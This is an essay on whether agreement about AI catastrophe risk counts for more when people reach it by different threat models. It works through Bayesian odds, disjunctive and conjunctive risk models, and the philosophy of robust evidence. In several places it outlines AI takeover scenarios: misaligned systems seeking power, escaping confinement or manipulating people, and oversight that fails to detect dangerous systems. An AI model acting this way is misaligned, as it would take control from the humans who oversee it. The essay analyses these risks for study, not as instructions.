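# Does agreement on AI risk count for more when it is reached through different threat models?

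## What the agreement is, and three ways it could matter

Many researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe for humanity, but they disagree about how, and some reject one another's accounts outright. Philosophers of science have long studied when agreement between different methods or witnesses makes a conclusion more credible. The same question applies to AI risk, where the agreement could count for more, or for less, because people reach it in different ways.

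Suppose three people all think AI may cause a catastrophe. Ruth expects a company to build a single system far more capable than any human, with goals its developers did not intend, and she expects that system to seize control. Omar thinks a sudden seizure is unlikely. He expects companies and governments to hand one decision after another to AI systems that optimize for easily measured targets, until people can no longer change course. Lena doubts that AI systems will have aims of their own. She worries that a group of people will deliberately use an obedient system to build a weapon that kills billions.

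Real researchers divide along these lines. In August 2020 the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 of them answered. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe (one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) and estimated the probability of each of five scenarios, which included versions of Ruth's, Omar's and Lena's. The median answer for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, with 20% for "other scenarios". Individual answers varied widely. 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less, but every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The figures are old, but researchers still divide the subject in a similar way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, sorts severe risks into misuse, misalignment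 (systems with aims their developers did not intend), mistakes and structural risks.

Ruth, Omar and Lena each have a threat model, which is an account of how AI would cause a catastrophe, with the steps and premises it needs. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah splits a threat model into a development model, which covers how people arrive at powerful AI, and a risk model, which covers how that AI leads to catastrophe. A threat model's mechanism is the causal path it describes. Two threat models can have much the same mechanism but different premises. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini give three reasons why AI systems that seek power might get it: they could be far more able than humans, there could be very many copies of them, or humans could hand power over. Someone who believes only in the superior ability and someone who believes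 only in the many copies would both expect a takeover, but from different premises.

The headline conclusion is the claim that Ruth, Omar and Lena share, namely that AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe.

On one view, their differences make the headline conclusion more secure. If a critic showed that no single system will ever pull far ahead of the rest, Ruth's threat model would fail, but Omar's and Lena's would be unaffected. A commenter on *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* called the case for AI risk "highly disjunctive", meaning that only one of several arguments has to hold, and thought that people who engage with the details would probably find at least one convincing. Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) gives a comparison credited to Beth Barnes. Before nuclear weapons existed, people could have feared deliberate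 use, accidental use, a chain reaction much larger than anyone anticipated, or the effect on politics. They would have been right to worry, even though they disagreed about why.

On the other view, the differences are a warning. Omar thinks Ruth's argument is bad, and Ruth thinks the same of his. If both are right, all they share is a general sense that AI is dangerous, which they had before they found arguments for it. In a 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel used the term "justification drift" for when a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change, and he took such drift as a possible sign of motivated reasoning. Ngo makes the same point alongside his nuclear comparison. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, points to selection effects on which arguments people discover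 and pass on. But drift over time is different from variety at one time, since a community could hold three threat models side by side for decades without drifting.

### Three meanings of "many routes, one conclusion"

The phrase can mean that a catastrophe could come about in several ways, which is a claim about the world that one person can make alone. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* is a reply to a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. The reply puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, and the chance that AI brings about extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at perhaps 8%. Someone who accepts both figures should be more worried than someone who accepts only one, because the total risk is the probability that at least one of these outcomes happens.

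It can also mean that there are several arguments for the conclusion. The number of arguments need not match the number of ways disaster could happen. Bales and colleagues review two influential arguments. One is that AI systems with goals will tend to seek power, because power helps with a wide variety of goals. The other, the singularity hypothesis, is that human-level AI will lead quickly to systems far beyond human ability. Both concern the same kind of catastrophe, since the singularity hypothesis mainly explains where very capable power-seekers would come from. An argument also need not specify how disaster would happen. For example, the strong form of the last of Ngo's six arguments is that humans control the world largely because of their intelligence, so much more intelligent entities will end up controlling our future unless there are reliable ways to prevent it.

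The combined weight of several arguments depends on how strong each one is and how much it adds to the others. Ngo counts his six as distinct because a person can believe any one of them without believing the rest, but he also says that they overlap a good deal and that most of them originate from the first or build on it. Similarly, after reviewing the literature on threat models for misaligned AI, DeepMind's AGI Safety team thought that many of the models rely on similar arguments and that researchers may agree more than their disputes suggest. So an argument that a person could accept on its own may still add little to the previous one.

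Agreement could also matter simply because several people believe the conclusion. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* names people who have discussed its arguments favourably. For the argument that a more intelligent species would come to dominate humans, it lists Joe Carlsmith, Richard Ngo, Stuart Russell and Nick Bostrom. Their agreement rests on a single argument, but it may still count for something because four capable people examined that argument and did not reject it. How much it counts for depends on how good their judgement is and whether they examined the argument separately.

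Removing a route, an argument or an opinion shows how the three meanings differ. If governments find a reliable way to stop anyone from building weapons with AI, Lena's route closes, while Ruth's and Omar's remain as likely as before. If a philosopher finds a flaw in one of two arguments for expecting an AI takeover, people have less reason to expect it, but the takeover itself is as likely as before. If Omar admits that he took his view from a friend without checking it, there is one fewer opinion to count, but we learn nothing new about AI.

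Much of the dispute comes from switching between these meanings, which is easy to do. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about extinction with many prominent signatories. The Decoder quoted a response from Charlotte Siegmann, co-founder of a think tank that studies AI risks. She said there were "many reasons to be concerned", listed abuse, competition, ignorance, carelessness and the unsolved problem of controlling AI, and added that the letter underlined this. She mostly lists ways for things to go wrong. The word "reasons" makes them sound like arguments, and the letter adds the agreement of its signatories. All of this could be true, but a reader who wants to know how much support the conclusion has would need to evaluate each part separately.

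Sceptics can make the opposite mistake of inferring that Ruth and Lena have refuted each other, since they expect different disasters. Ruth can think a takeover more likely than a deliberate attack and still grant that an attack might happen. The disagreement between Ruth and Lena should trouble an onlooker only when Ruth says that Lena's reasons are bad.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

To say how far any of this should move a belief, one needs a rule for weighing evidence. Bayes' rule does the job, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the probability that a hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 5% is 5 to 95, or 1:19. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The rule, as the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* sets it out, is a single multiplication:

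posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence comes in and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

Suppose the hypothesis is that AI will cause a catastrophe, and the prior is 5%. Someone then produces an argument with a likelihood ratio of 3, which moves the odds from 1:19 to 3:19. To convert odds to probabilities, we divide each term by the sum of the two. *Introduction to Bayes rule odds form* does this in its own example, converting odds of 3:4 to 0.43 and 0.57. Here the probability is 3/(3 + 19) = 3/22, or 13.6%. Multiplying the 5% by 3 would give 15%, which is close, but this shortcut fails for larger priors. With a prior of 50%, it would give 150%, while the correct answer is 75%.

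An argument can have a likelihood ratio, even though it is not a measurement, because the evidence is that researchers looked for and found an argument this good. Suppose that 5 of 100 possible futures contain an AI catastrophe, and that researchers find an argument this good in 60% of the futures with a catastrophe and 20% of the others. They then find it in 3 futures with a catastrophe and 19 without. Anyone who has seen the argument is in one of those 22 futures, 3 of which end in catastrophe.

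An impressive argument can also provide no evidence. Suppose that clever people who look for dangers find an argument this good 60% of the time whether or not a catastrophe is coming. They then find one in 3 of the 5 futures with a catastrophe and in 57 of the 95 without one. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability of catastrophe is still 3 out of 60, or 5%. If the selection effects that Sempere describes are strong, they push the ratio toward 1. Nobody has measured the ratio for any argument about AI, and the earlier ratio of 3 is only an illustration. A second argument multiplies the odds again, but its ratio must be calculated given that the first argument is already known. If the second argument mostly repeats the first, that ratio will be close to 1.

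### What the headline conclusion leaves open

Bayes' rule requires a hypothesis with definite content. "AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe" is too vague because it's unclear how large a risk counts as serious. Suppose Ruth puts the probability of a catastrophe at 70%, Omar at 15% and Lena at 2%. All three might accept the claim as worded, but they would disagree once someone made it precise.

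| Reading of the headline conclusion | Ruth (70%) | Omar (15%) | Lena (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe is possible | agrees | agrees | agrees |
| Its probability is above 5% | agrees | agrees | disagrees |
| It is more likely than not | agrees | disagrees | disagrees |

The real spread of estimates is wider. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites an estimate of 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and one of effectively zero from Yann LeCun. Bales and colleagues also find little consensus in the literature. Some writers take extinction to be the default outcome, Carlsmith's 2022 estimate was above 10% by 2070, and others doubt that the risk is even that significant. The 2020 survey cannot narrow this range because its questions assumed that a catastrophe had occurred. Respondents who thought a catastrophe almost impossible could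 have given the same answers as those who thought it almost certain.

Intelligence analysts had the same problem decades ago. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, took this to mean about 65%. According to an account quoted in *How likely is "likely"?* (Collins, 2018), when he asked members of the Board of National Estimates what they thought, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent later argued in *Words of Estimative Probability* for using a few odds expressions consistently. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey that found general agreement on what "probable" means and much disagreement about other expressions.

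The results of surveys of AI experts can depend heavily on the wording. Field emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning or AI safety, and 111 took part, so the sample may not be representative. Of those, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements if the same people answered both questions. The statements are compatible, because someone who puts the risk at 2% and hears others say 20% can think the risk is overstated and still want researchers to work on it. But a newspaper could report either majority concern or widespread doubt from the same answers.

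"Catastrophe" is also loosely defined. Bales and colleagues use it for globally devastating harm or for threats to human existence, autonomy or potential. The Center for AI Safety statement is about extinction, and doesn't specify a mechanism or a probability. The gradual loss of influence that Omar worries about need not kill anyone. It is a catastrophe under the first definition, but if the word means only extinction, Omar and a sceptic may not disagree.

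How strong the evidence from agreement must be therefore depends on the claim it is meant to support. If the prior probability of a catastrophe is 5%, no further argument is needed to claim that one is possible. Any argument with a likelihood ratio above 1 raises the probability above 5%, but the arguments together would need a likelihood ratio above 19 to make a catastrophe more likely than not.

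## Several ways for disaster to happen

If any one of Ruth's, Omar's and Lena's threat models came true, there would be a catastrophe. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a model like this disjunctive, because any of several conditions leads to the disaster. The disaster is therefore at least as probable as the most probable condition. In a conjunctive model, several conditions must hold together, so the disaster is at most as probable as the least probable of them. Real cases usually mix the two. Here the three routes form a disjunction, but Lena's route is itself a conjunction, because it needs a system that can design the weapon, a group that wants to use it and a failure by everyone else to stop them.

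Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, recommends considering several ways AI could lead to disaster. Most discussion, he writes, has concerned a single story, in which a research group builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities as broad as a human's), and the AGI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics object that the story has many specific details, each of which makes it less probable. Sotala agrees and responds by varying the details. An AI would not have to be superintelligent in every respect if it were good enough at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people. It would not have to escape either, because its owners might release it to make money or because they thought it was safe, or they might keep it officially confined while following all of its advice.

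Sotala describes four scenarios that combine these options in different ways. The first is the familiar takeover. In the second, companies and governments hand over functions to AI systems until they depend on them, which is close to what Omar expects. In the third, many fairly weak AI systems attack early because each expects a stronger rival to act first. In the fourth, Google follows the advice of a strategy AI until the company is the dominant world power.

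This is a good answer to someone who dismisses AI risk because the familiar takeover story is unlikely. But a longer list of scenarios doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk. Suppose someone puts the chance of a disastrous escape at 10%, then reads that an AI could escape either by manipulating people or by exploiting a technical weakness. If the 10% already covered every kind of escape, it includes both of these. The estimate should go up only if the list includes something the person had overlooked or underrated.

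### What three routes add up to

Suppose each of three routes to catastrophe has a probability of 10%. Out of 1,000 possible futures, each route then happens in 100. The total number of futures with a catastrophe depends on how much these groups overlap.

If the routes are mutually exclusive, a catastrophe happens in 300 futures, or 30%. If they are independent, 900 futures avoid the first route, 810 of those also avoid the second, and 729 avoid all three. That leaves 271 futures with a catastrophe, or 27.1%. If any future with one route has all three, only 100 futures contain a catastrophe, or 10%.

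The routes could also have a shared premise, which is an assumption that they all need, so that they all fail if it is false. For example, all three might need AI to become far more capable than it is today. Suppose that the premise has a probability of 20%, and that if it is true, each route has a 50% chance, independently of the others. Each route still has a probability of 10% overall. The premise is true in 200 of the 1,000 futures. Of those, 100 avoid the first route, 50 avoid the first two, and 25 avoid all three, so 175 end in catastrophe:

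total = 0.20 × (1 − 0.5³) = 0.20 × 0.875 = 17.5%

If the premise has a probability of 90% and nothing else changes, the total is 0.90 × 0.875 = 78.75%.

| How the three routes are related | Probability of each route | Probability of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| They exclude one another | 10% | 30% |
| They are independent | 10% | 27.1% |
| They share a premise with probability 20% | 10% | 17.5% |
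| They coincide | 10% | 10% |
| They share a premise with probability 90% | 45% | 78.75% |

A shared premise also limits how much additional routes can add. If the premise has a 20% probability, a fourth route like the others would raise the total probability of disaster from 17.5% to 18.75%, and no number of extra routes could raise it above 20%. If the routes were independent, a fourth at 10% would raise the total from 27.1% to 34.4%.

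The same limit affects what a critic can achieve. Someone who completely refutes one of the three routes lowers the total from 17.5% to 15%. Someone who shows that the premise is only half as likely as people thought lowers it to 8.75%, without saying anything about any particular route. Two people could therefore agree that there are three routes, agree on how likely each is if the premise holds, and still end up at 17.5% and 78.75%. Calling AI risk disjunctive does not settle their disagreement. They would need to discuss the premise. (Which premises the main AI threat models really share is a separate matter.)

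Measures against one scenario might also make another worse, as *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out. Governments could restrict access to the most capable models, which would make it harder for Lena's group to build its weapon. But this could also concentrate power among those who still have access. Giving everyone access could avoid that concentration but make the weapon easier to build. So blocking Lena's route leaves the rest of the risk unchanged only if the method doesn't create another route or make an existing one more likely.

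### Asking about each route when the others fail

Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI safety, published a list of arguments for AI risk that he described as disjunctive. Richard Ngo asked him how hard he had tried to imagine each argument on the assumption that the others were false. For example, would Dai's arguments still be compelling if Eliezer Yudkowsky were wrong about intelligence explosions and Paul Christiano were wrong about AI systems that seek influence? The answer bears on how much each route to disaster adds to the case for AI risk.

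Dai replied that he thought he had done this. If Yudkowsky was wrong, there would be no intelligence explosion. If Christiano was wrong, someone would succeed in building AGI that tries to do what its operators want, and Dai had written many of his arguments with that situation in mind. Ngo said this made sense and withdrew his questions.

Ngo's question is the right test for a disjunctive case because a route adds to the total only in those futures where the other routes have not already led to catastrophe. For any three routes A, B and C:

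P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B without A) + P(C without A or B)

With the shared premise at 20%, the three terms are 10%, 5% and 2.5%, which add up to 17.5%. The second term is 5% because half of the second route's 10% probability is in futures where the first route also happens. If the routes are independent, the terms are 10%, 9% and 8.1%. If the routes always happen together, the terms are 10%, 0% and 0%, so the second and third routes add nothing, however convincing they seem on their own.

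The answer to Ngo's question depends on why the other arguments fail. Christiano could be wrong because people learn to build obedient AI systems. Lena could still be right in that case, since she expects people to misuse an obedient system. But if he is wrong because AI never becomes capable enough to matter, she is wrong too. In the numerical example, if the first route doesn't happen, the second has a 50% chance if the shared premise is true and no chance if it is false. If we know only that the first route didn't happen, the second happens in 50 of the remaining 900 futures, or 5.6%. Someone who tests a list of arguments by imagining only failures that leave the shared premise true will overestimate how much each argument adds.

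Dai's arguments can pass this test and still describe small risks. Ngo continued to disagree with him after withdrawing the question. He thought the burden of proof was on people who propose a way for the world to end, and that Dai's claim that AI could be more dangerous than anything before it, even if it did what its operators wanted, was very bold. Dai answered that the damage civilization can do to itself has grown with its power, citing the world wars, nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics. Dai also took COVID-19 as a reason to doubt that people would respond well once a danger became apparent, while the lockdowns and the resilience of essential services had made Ngo a little more optimistic. How well people respond affects the risk from many routes at once, so this disagreement could change the estimate of total risk a lot even if Dai's routes are distinct.

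### Does disaster or survival need many things to happen?

So far, disaster has had several routes, but some careful estimates of AI risk use a single route with several steps. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that the following would all have to be true by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people.
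2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause serious harm, such as more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
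6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true. He can therefore multiply the six numbers to get the probability that all six premises hold, even if they are not independent. His result was about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. The estimate covers only this route, and Carlsmith says there are many other ways to be worried about AI.

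Soares thinks that this way of arguing tends to produce low answers. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares, 2021), he notes that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability of around 50%. With *n* steps, the answer then drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six. The number of steps is partly a choice of presentation, so that choice would drive the result. Soares's own rough estimate also fell with more steps, though by less, from 77% for a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument to 69% for all six.

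Carlsmith had also restated his argument as a list of ways for things to go well. Soares replied that this changes nothing. If disaster needs six things to go wrong, humanity survives when any one of them goes right, and a 5% chance of disaster becomes a 95% chance of survival. He wanted Carlsmith to consider a model in which survival requires many things to go right. In his example, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture that takes the problem seriously. If someone gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which Soares said were not his own numbers, the chance of survival would be 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 22.5%.

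They do show what the two men disagree about. Suppose the three requirements are independent. All three go well in 22.5% of futures, and all three go badly in 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 5%. In the other 72.5%, some go well and some go badly. If one failure is enough for disaster, these mixed futures all end badly and the risk is 77.5%. If disaster needs all three to fail, the mixed futures all end well and the risk is 5%. (By coincidence, these are almost exactly Soares's and Carlsmith's own estimates.) So someone could agree with both men about how likely each requirement is to go well and still not know whether the risk is 5% or 77.5%.

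To choose between the models, we need to know what happens in a mixed future, such as one where the technical problem is easy but people have only ten years to solve it. In reply to Soares's example, Carlsmith saw some chance of survival with less than 20 years to prepare, and some chance that a research community that wasn't very competent would still solve an easy problem. That seems right, but a mere chance of survival also counts against the opposite extreme, where one success always saves humanity. If mixed futures have an even chance of ending well, the risk in this example is 5% + 36.25%, or about 41%.

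Carlsmith also replied more generally that some arguments really do depend on many things happening, and he thinks it is correct to split those into steps. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He said a good presentation should show the "true conjunctiveness" of such arguments without exaggerating it. If one underlying factor affects several steps, he would make that factor a premise and estimate it directly. He thought at least three of his own claims were separate and unavoidable: that AI of this kind will arrive by 2070, that misalignment is a serious problem, and that people will fail to solve it.

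This seems a better response to Soares than changing the number of steps, but it doesn't address every worry about Carlsmith's approach. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* argues that Carlsmith's report encourages readers to ask how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, when they should ask how humanity could reach a state where a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. After getting past one dangerous system, humanity still has to deal with the next, so readers who count the first escape as survival will underestimate the risk.

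Soares later gave his own list of more than a dozen things that have to go right, from cautious developers to good technical research. He acknowledged that they are correlated, because a world competent enough to get one right would probably get others right too, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He still put the risk above 90%, because he thought humanity's general competence was low. That competence is a shared premise like the one in the table, except that here survival depends on it. Correlation lowers the risk when a single failure is enough for disaster, because the failures tend to occur in the same futures, but it raises the risk when disaster requires every safeguard to fail.

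### Four ways to survive

Safeguards that all have to fail are the subject of a paper by three philosophers. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
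- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals do not lead them to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: some of these systems do have dangerous goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

The philosophers treat the four stories as layers of protection, and humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. They argue that each story faces a serious challenge. Money and talent are pouring into AI, which makes a technical plateau less likely. Developers are in a race, which makes a ban hard to agree on. AI systems and humans will compete for resources and control, which makes alignment difficult. Oversight must be almost perfect for a very long time, but the people and tools that provide it are fallible. They say the four challenges are "structurally independent", so an optimist has to answer each one separately.

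To estimate the probability of destruction, they multiply the chance that there is no technical plateau by the chance that there is no ban given that, and so on through the four layers. A moderate optimist who gives each layer a 50% chance of working if the earlier ones have failed gets 0.5⁴ = 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each layer 10% gets 0.9⁴ = 65.61%, and a strong optimist who gives each layer 90% gets 0.1⁴ = 0.01%. The pessimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, so over four layers their estimates of destruction differ by a factor of 9⁴ = 6,561.

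Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's numbers because each story faces challenges, and they conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. A lower estimate requires a lot of confidence. Someone who is 80% confident that one of the two plateaus will happen would also have to be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work if neither did, since 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%.

One could easily misuse this method by judging each story separately and then multiplying the probabilities. Suppose each of four layers has a 50% chance of failing when considered alone. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%. If the layers always fail together, it is 50%, and multiplying would underestimate the risk by a factor of eight.

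A partial correlation can matter a lot too. Suppose the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent about AI, and a ban, alignment and oversight each fail 20% of the time in a competent world and 80% of the time in an incompetent one. Each still fails half the time overall. All three fail in 0.2³ = 0.8% of competent worlds and 0.8³ = 51.2% of incompetent ones, which averages 26%. A technical plateau presumably doesn't depend on competence, so its chance of failing stays at 50%. The risk is then 13%, about twice the figure for independent layers.

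The formula allows for all this, because each number is supposed to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier failures have happened. But the numbers are hard to choose. After learning that humanity had failed to ban dangerous research and then built powerful systems with dangerous goals, most people should probably be less hopeful about oversight than they were at the start.

The failures might not be independent even if the challenges are different. The three philosophers say that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap, since AI systems in conflict with humans would be harder both to align and to control. Their arguments also suggest that developers' desire for more powerful systems works against three of the four layers. It makes a ban difficult, it would lead developers to build another system if the first was harmless but useless to them, and it would tempt them to make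 a safe system more powerful.

Success in one layer can also weaken another. In one of the paper's scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Because there is no accident, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

### Adding up risks is not confirmation

Ruth could do all of this arithmetic without meeting Omar or Lena, because it only involves adding up the risk from each route to catastrophe. More routes make a catastrophe more probable, whether or not people agree.

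Confirmation by agreement is different because it treats Omar's and Lena's opinions as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends partly on conditional independence, which is a property of the evidence, not of the routes to disaster. Accepting one route also doesn't make another more likely. If Lena convinces Ruth that a deliberate attack is possible, Ruth's estimate of the total risk goes up, but she has no more reason than before to expect an AI to seize control.

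People who confuse the two can end up with a higher number than anyone's reasons support. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena each give their own route 10% and the other two routes zero, so each puts the total risk at 10%. An onlooker who adds the three figures will get 30%, three times what any of them believes. She has counted each person's 10% for their own route and ignored the zeros the other two gave it. If she averaged the three estimates for each route, each route would get about 3.3%, and the total would be 10% if the routes exclude one another.

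## What makes separate pieces of evidence independent

William Whewell, a 19th-century Cambridge scholar, thought that the best evidence for a theory comes from facts of a kind that nobody had in mind when forming it. When inductions from different classes of facts arrive at the same theory, he called this consilience. His model case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell* explains, was Newton's law of gravitation. Newton inferred from the orbits of Jupiter's moons that a force draws them towards Jupiter and weakens with the square of the distance. He separately inferred from the orbits of the planets that a force draws them towards the Sun and weakens in the same way. Falling bodies on Earth fitted too, so he could bring all three under one law.

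Whewell had two related tests, prediction and coherence. Newton's theory passed the first when astronomers used it to predict the existence and position of Neptune, which they found in 1846. A theory is coherent if it can explain new facts without changes made just to fit them. Newton's theory needed no new assumptions to explain the tides. But phlogiston, a substance that chemists once used to explain chemical combination, could account for the weights of bodies only if it had negative weight.

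Whewell wrote that a correct prediction is "nothing strange, if the theory be true, but quite unaccountable, if it be not". In Bayesian terms, he is describing a very large likelihood ratio. Philosophers call this an argument from coincidence, because the evidence would be an extraordinary coincidence if the theory were false.

### Perrin's count of molecules

The usual example of such an argument is from physics. At the beginning of the 20th century, some scientists still doubted that molecules existed because nobody could see them. The French physicist Jean Perrin tried to determine Avogadro's constant, N, the number of molecules in a gram-molecule of any substance (the mass that, as a gas, takes up as much room as 2 grams of hydrogen).

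Perrin (1910), in *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality*, starts from the irregular movement of microscopic grains suspended in a liquid. The movement never stops, and earlier experiments had ruled out vibrations, currents and light as its cause. Perrin's explanation was that the molecules of the liquid are always hitting each grain, a little harder on one side than on the other. He then assumed that a grain has the same average energy as a molecule, as if it were just a very large molecule. If so, the grains in a still liquid should thin out with height, as air does on a mountain, and the rate at which they thin out gives N:

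N = RT ln(n₀/n) / (wh)

Here n₀ and n are the numbers of grains per unit volume at two levels a height h apart, w is the weight of a grain minus the buoyancy of the liquid, T is the temperature, and R is the gas constant. Perrin could measure everything on the right-hand side. By October 1908, after about 16,000 readings, he had a value of 70.5 × 10²².

Other physicists had estimated N from quite different phenomena. Coko, in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, gives the values available at the end of 1908:

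| Phenomenon | Estimate of N (× 10²²) |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | about 70 |
| Heights of suspended grains (Perrin) | 70.5 |
| Charge of the electron | 43 to 96 |
| Heat radiation (Planck, Lorentz) | 61, 77 |
| Radioactivity (Rutherford) | 62 to 77 |

The modern value is about 60 × 10²², so Perrin's own figure was 17% too high. But his argument for molecules didn't depend on an exact figure. By his account, the height experiment could have given any result from zero to infinity, yet all the estimates in the table lie between 10²³ and 10²⁴. Suppose there were no molecules and each of the five methods gave a meaningless number, equally likely to have any of ten orders of magnitude. The other four would all match the first only once in 10⁴ = 10,000 times. If each method could only give a yes or no, and did so at random, the other four would all match the first once in 2⁴ = 16 times.

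The philosopher Wesley Salmon made a similar point about witnesses to a crime. Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, develops the example. Ten witnesses report the same taxi licence plate, a random string of six characters, each a letter or a digit. There are 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible strings, so even two people would almost never agree by guessing. The witnesses' agreement is therefore impressive even if none of them is very reliable. But Hudson then supposes that the driver has a trick plate that displays false characters, so all ten are wrong about the real number. The precision of their reports shows that they weren't guessing, but something could still have misled them all. People in the 16th century could likewise agree, for different reasons, that the Sun goes round the Earth.

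Agreement that AI carries a serious risk is less impressive than either example, because it is closer to a yes-or-no answer. Ruth, Omar and Lena could all accept it despite their very different estimates. Their agreement would be more striking if they had all arrived at the same narrow range of probabilities, and even more so if they had not known one another's results. Perrin thought he had been lucky in this respect. Most of the other experimenters had worked at the same time as he did without knowing his results, so they couldn't have adjusted their figures to fit his.

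The evidence also had a real chance of going against Perrin. In 1908 Victor Henri filmed suspended grains and measured their movements. The results did not fit a formula that Einstein had derived by assuming that molecules cause the movement, and Henri concluded that the formula did not apply to the grains he had studied. Perrin at first doubted the formula. He then measured the movements of grains whose size he knew exactly, and the formula gave the same value of N as the height experiment.

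Philosophers still disagree about how much the agreement contributed. According to Coko, Hudson thinks Perrin had one very reliable method, the height experiment, and used it to check the others. Coko replies that the height experiment relied on too many doubtful assumptions to establish anything by itself. For example, Perrin had to assume that a law about drag on small spheres still held for microscopic grains. Agreement with methods that did not need those assumptions supported both the number and the assumptions. Coko's reading seems better, since Perrin himself used the agreement to defend his assumptions.

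### Two kinds of independence

A robustness argument is an argument that a result is more credible because different methods or models all give it. Philosophers usually add that the methods must be independent, but they can mean two things by this. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, separate them. (They leave aside agreement among theoretical models, which raises problems of its own.)

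Two lines of evidence are ontically independent when they rest on different materials, assumptions or theories, as Perrin's grains and Rutherford's radioactivity do. They are conditionally independent when, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one does not change the probability of the other.

The words "once it is settled" matter, as an example that Stegenga and Menon borrow from Branden Fitelson shows. A newspaper and a radio station report on the same baseball game. If the newspaper reports a home win, we expect the radio to report one too, so the reports are not independent in the everyday sense. But someone who already knows who won can learn nothing about the radio report from the newspaper, because the game is the only connection between the two.

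For a hypothesis H and two pieces of evidence E₁ and E₂, Stegenga and Menon give four conditions:

1. P(H | E₁) > P(H). The first piece of evidence supports the hypothesis.
2. P(H | E₂) > P(H). The second piece also supports it.
3. P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H). If the hypothesis is true, neither piece makes the other more or less likely.
4. P(E₁ and E₂ | not H) = P(E₁ | not H) × P(E₂ | not H). The same holds if the hypothesis is false.

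Dividing the third equation by the fourth shows that the likelihood ratio of the two pieces together is the product of their separate ratios. The earlier argument, which researchers find in 60% of the futures with an AI catastrophe and 20% of the others, raised the probability of catastrophe from 5% to 13.6%. Suppose a second argument has the same rates and the two are conditionally independent. Out of 10,000 possible futures, researchers then find both arguments in 180 of the 500 with a catastrophe and 380 of the 9,500 without one, so the probability of catastrophe is 180/560, or 32.1%. A third such argument reduces these counts to 108 and 76 and raises the probability to 58.7%.

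If the second argument repeats the first, researchers who find one always find the other, and the probability stays at 13.6%. Suppose instead that an onlooker thinks the second argument is equally likely to be new or a rewording of the first. Given the first argument, she should expect to see the second in 80% of futures with a catastrophe and 60% of the others, so its likelihood ratio is only 1.33.

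| Arguments | Odds of catastrophe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1:19 | 5% |
| One | 3:19 | 13.6% |
| Two, and the second repeats the first | 3:19 | 13.6% |
| Two, with an even chance of repetition | 4:19 | 17.4% |
| Two, conditionally independent | 9:19 | 32.1% |
| Three, conditionally independent | 27:19 | 58.7% |

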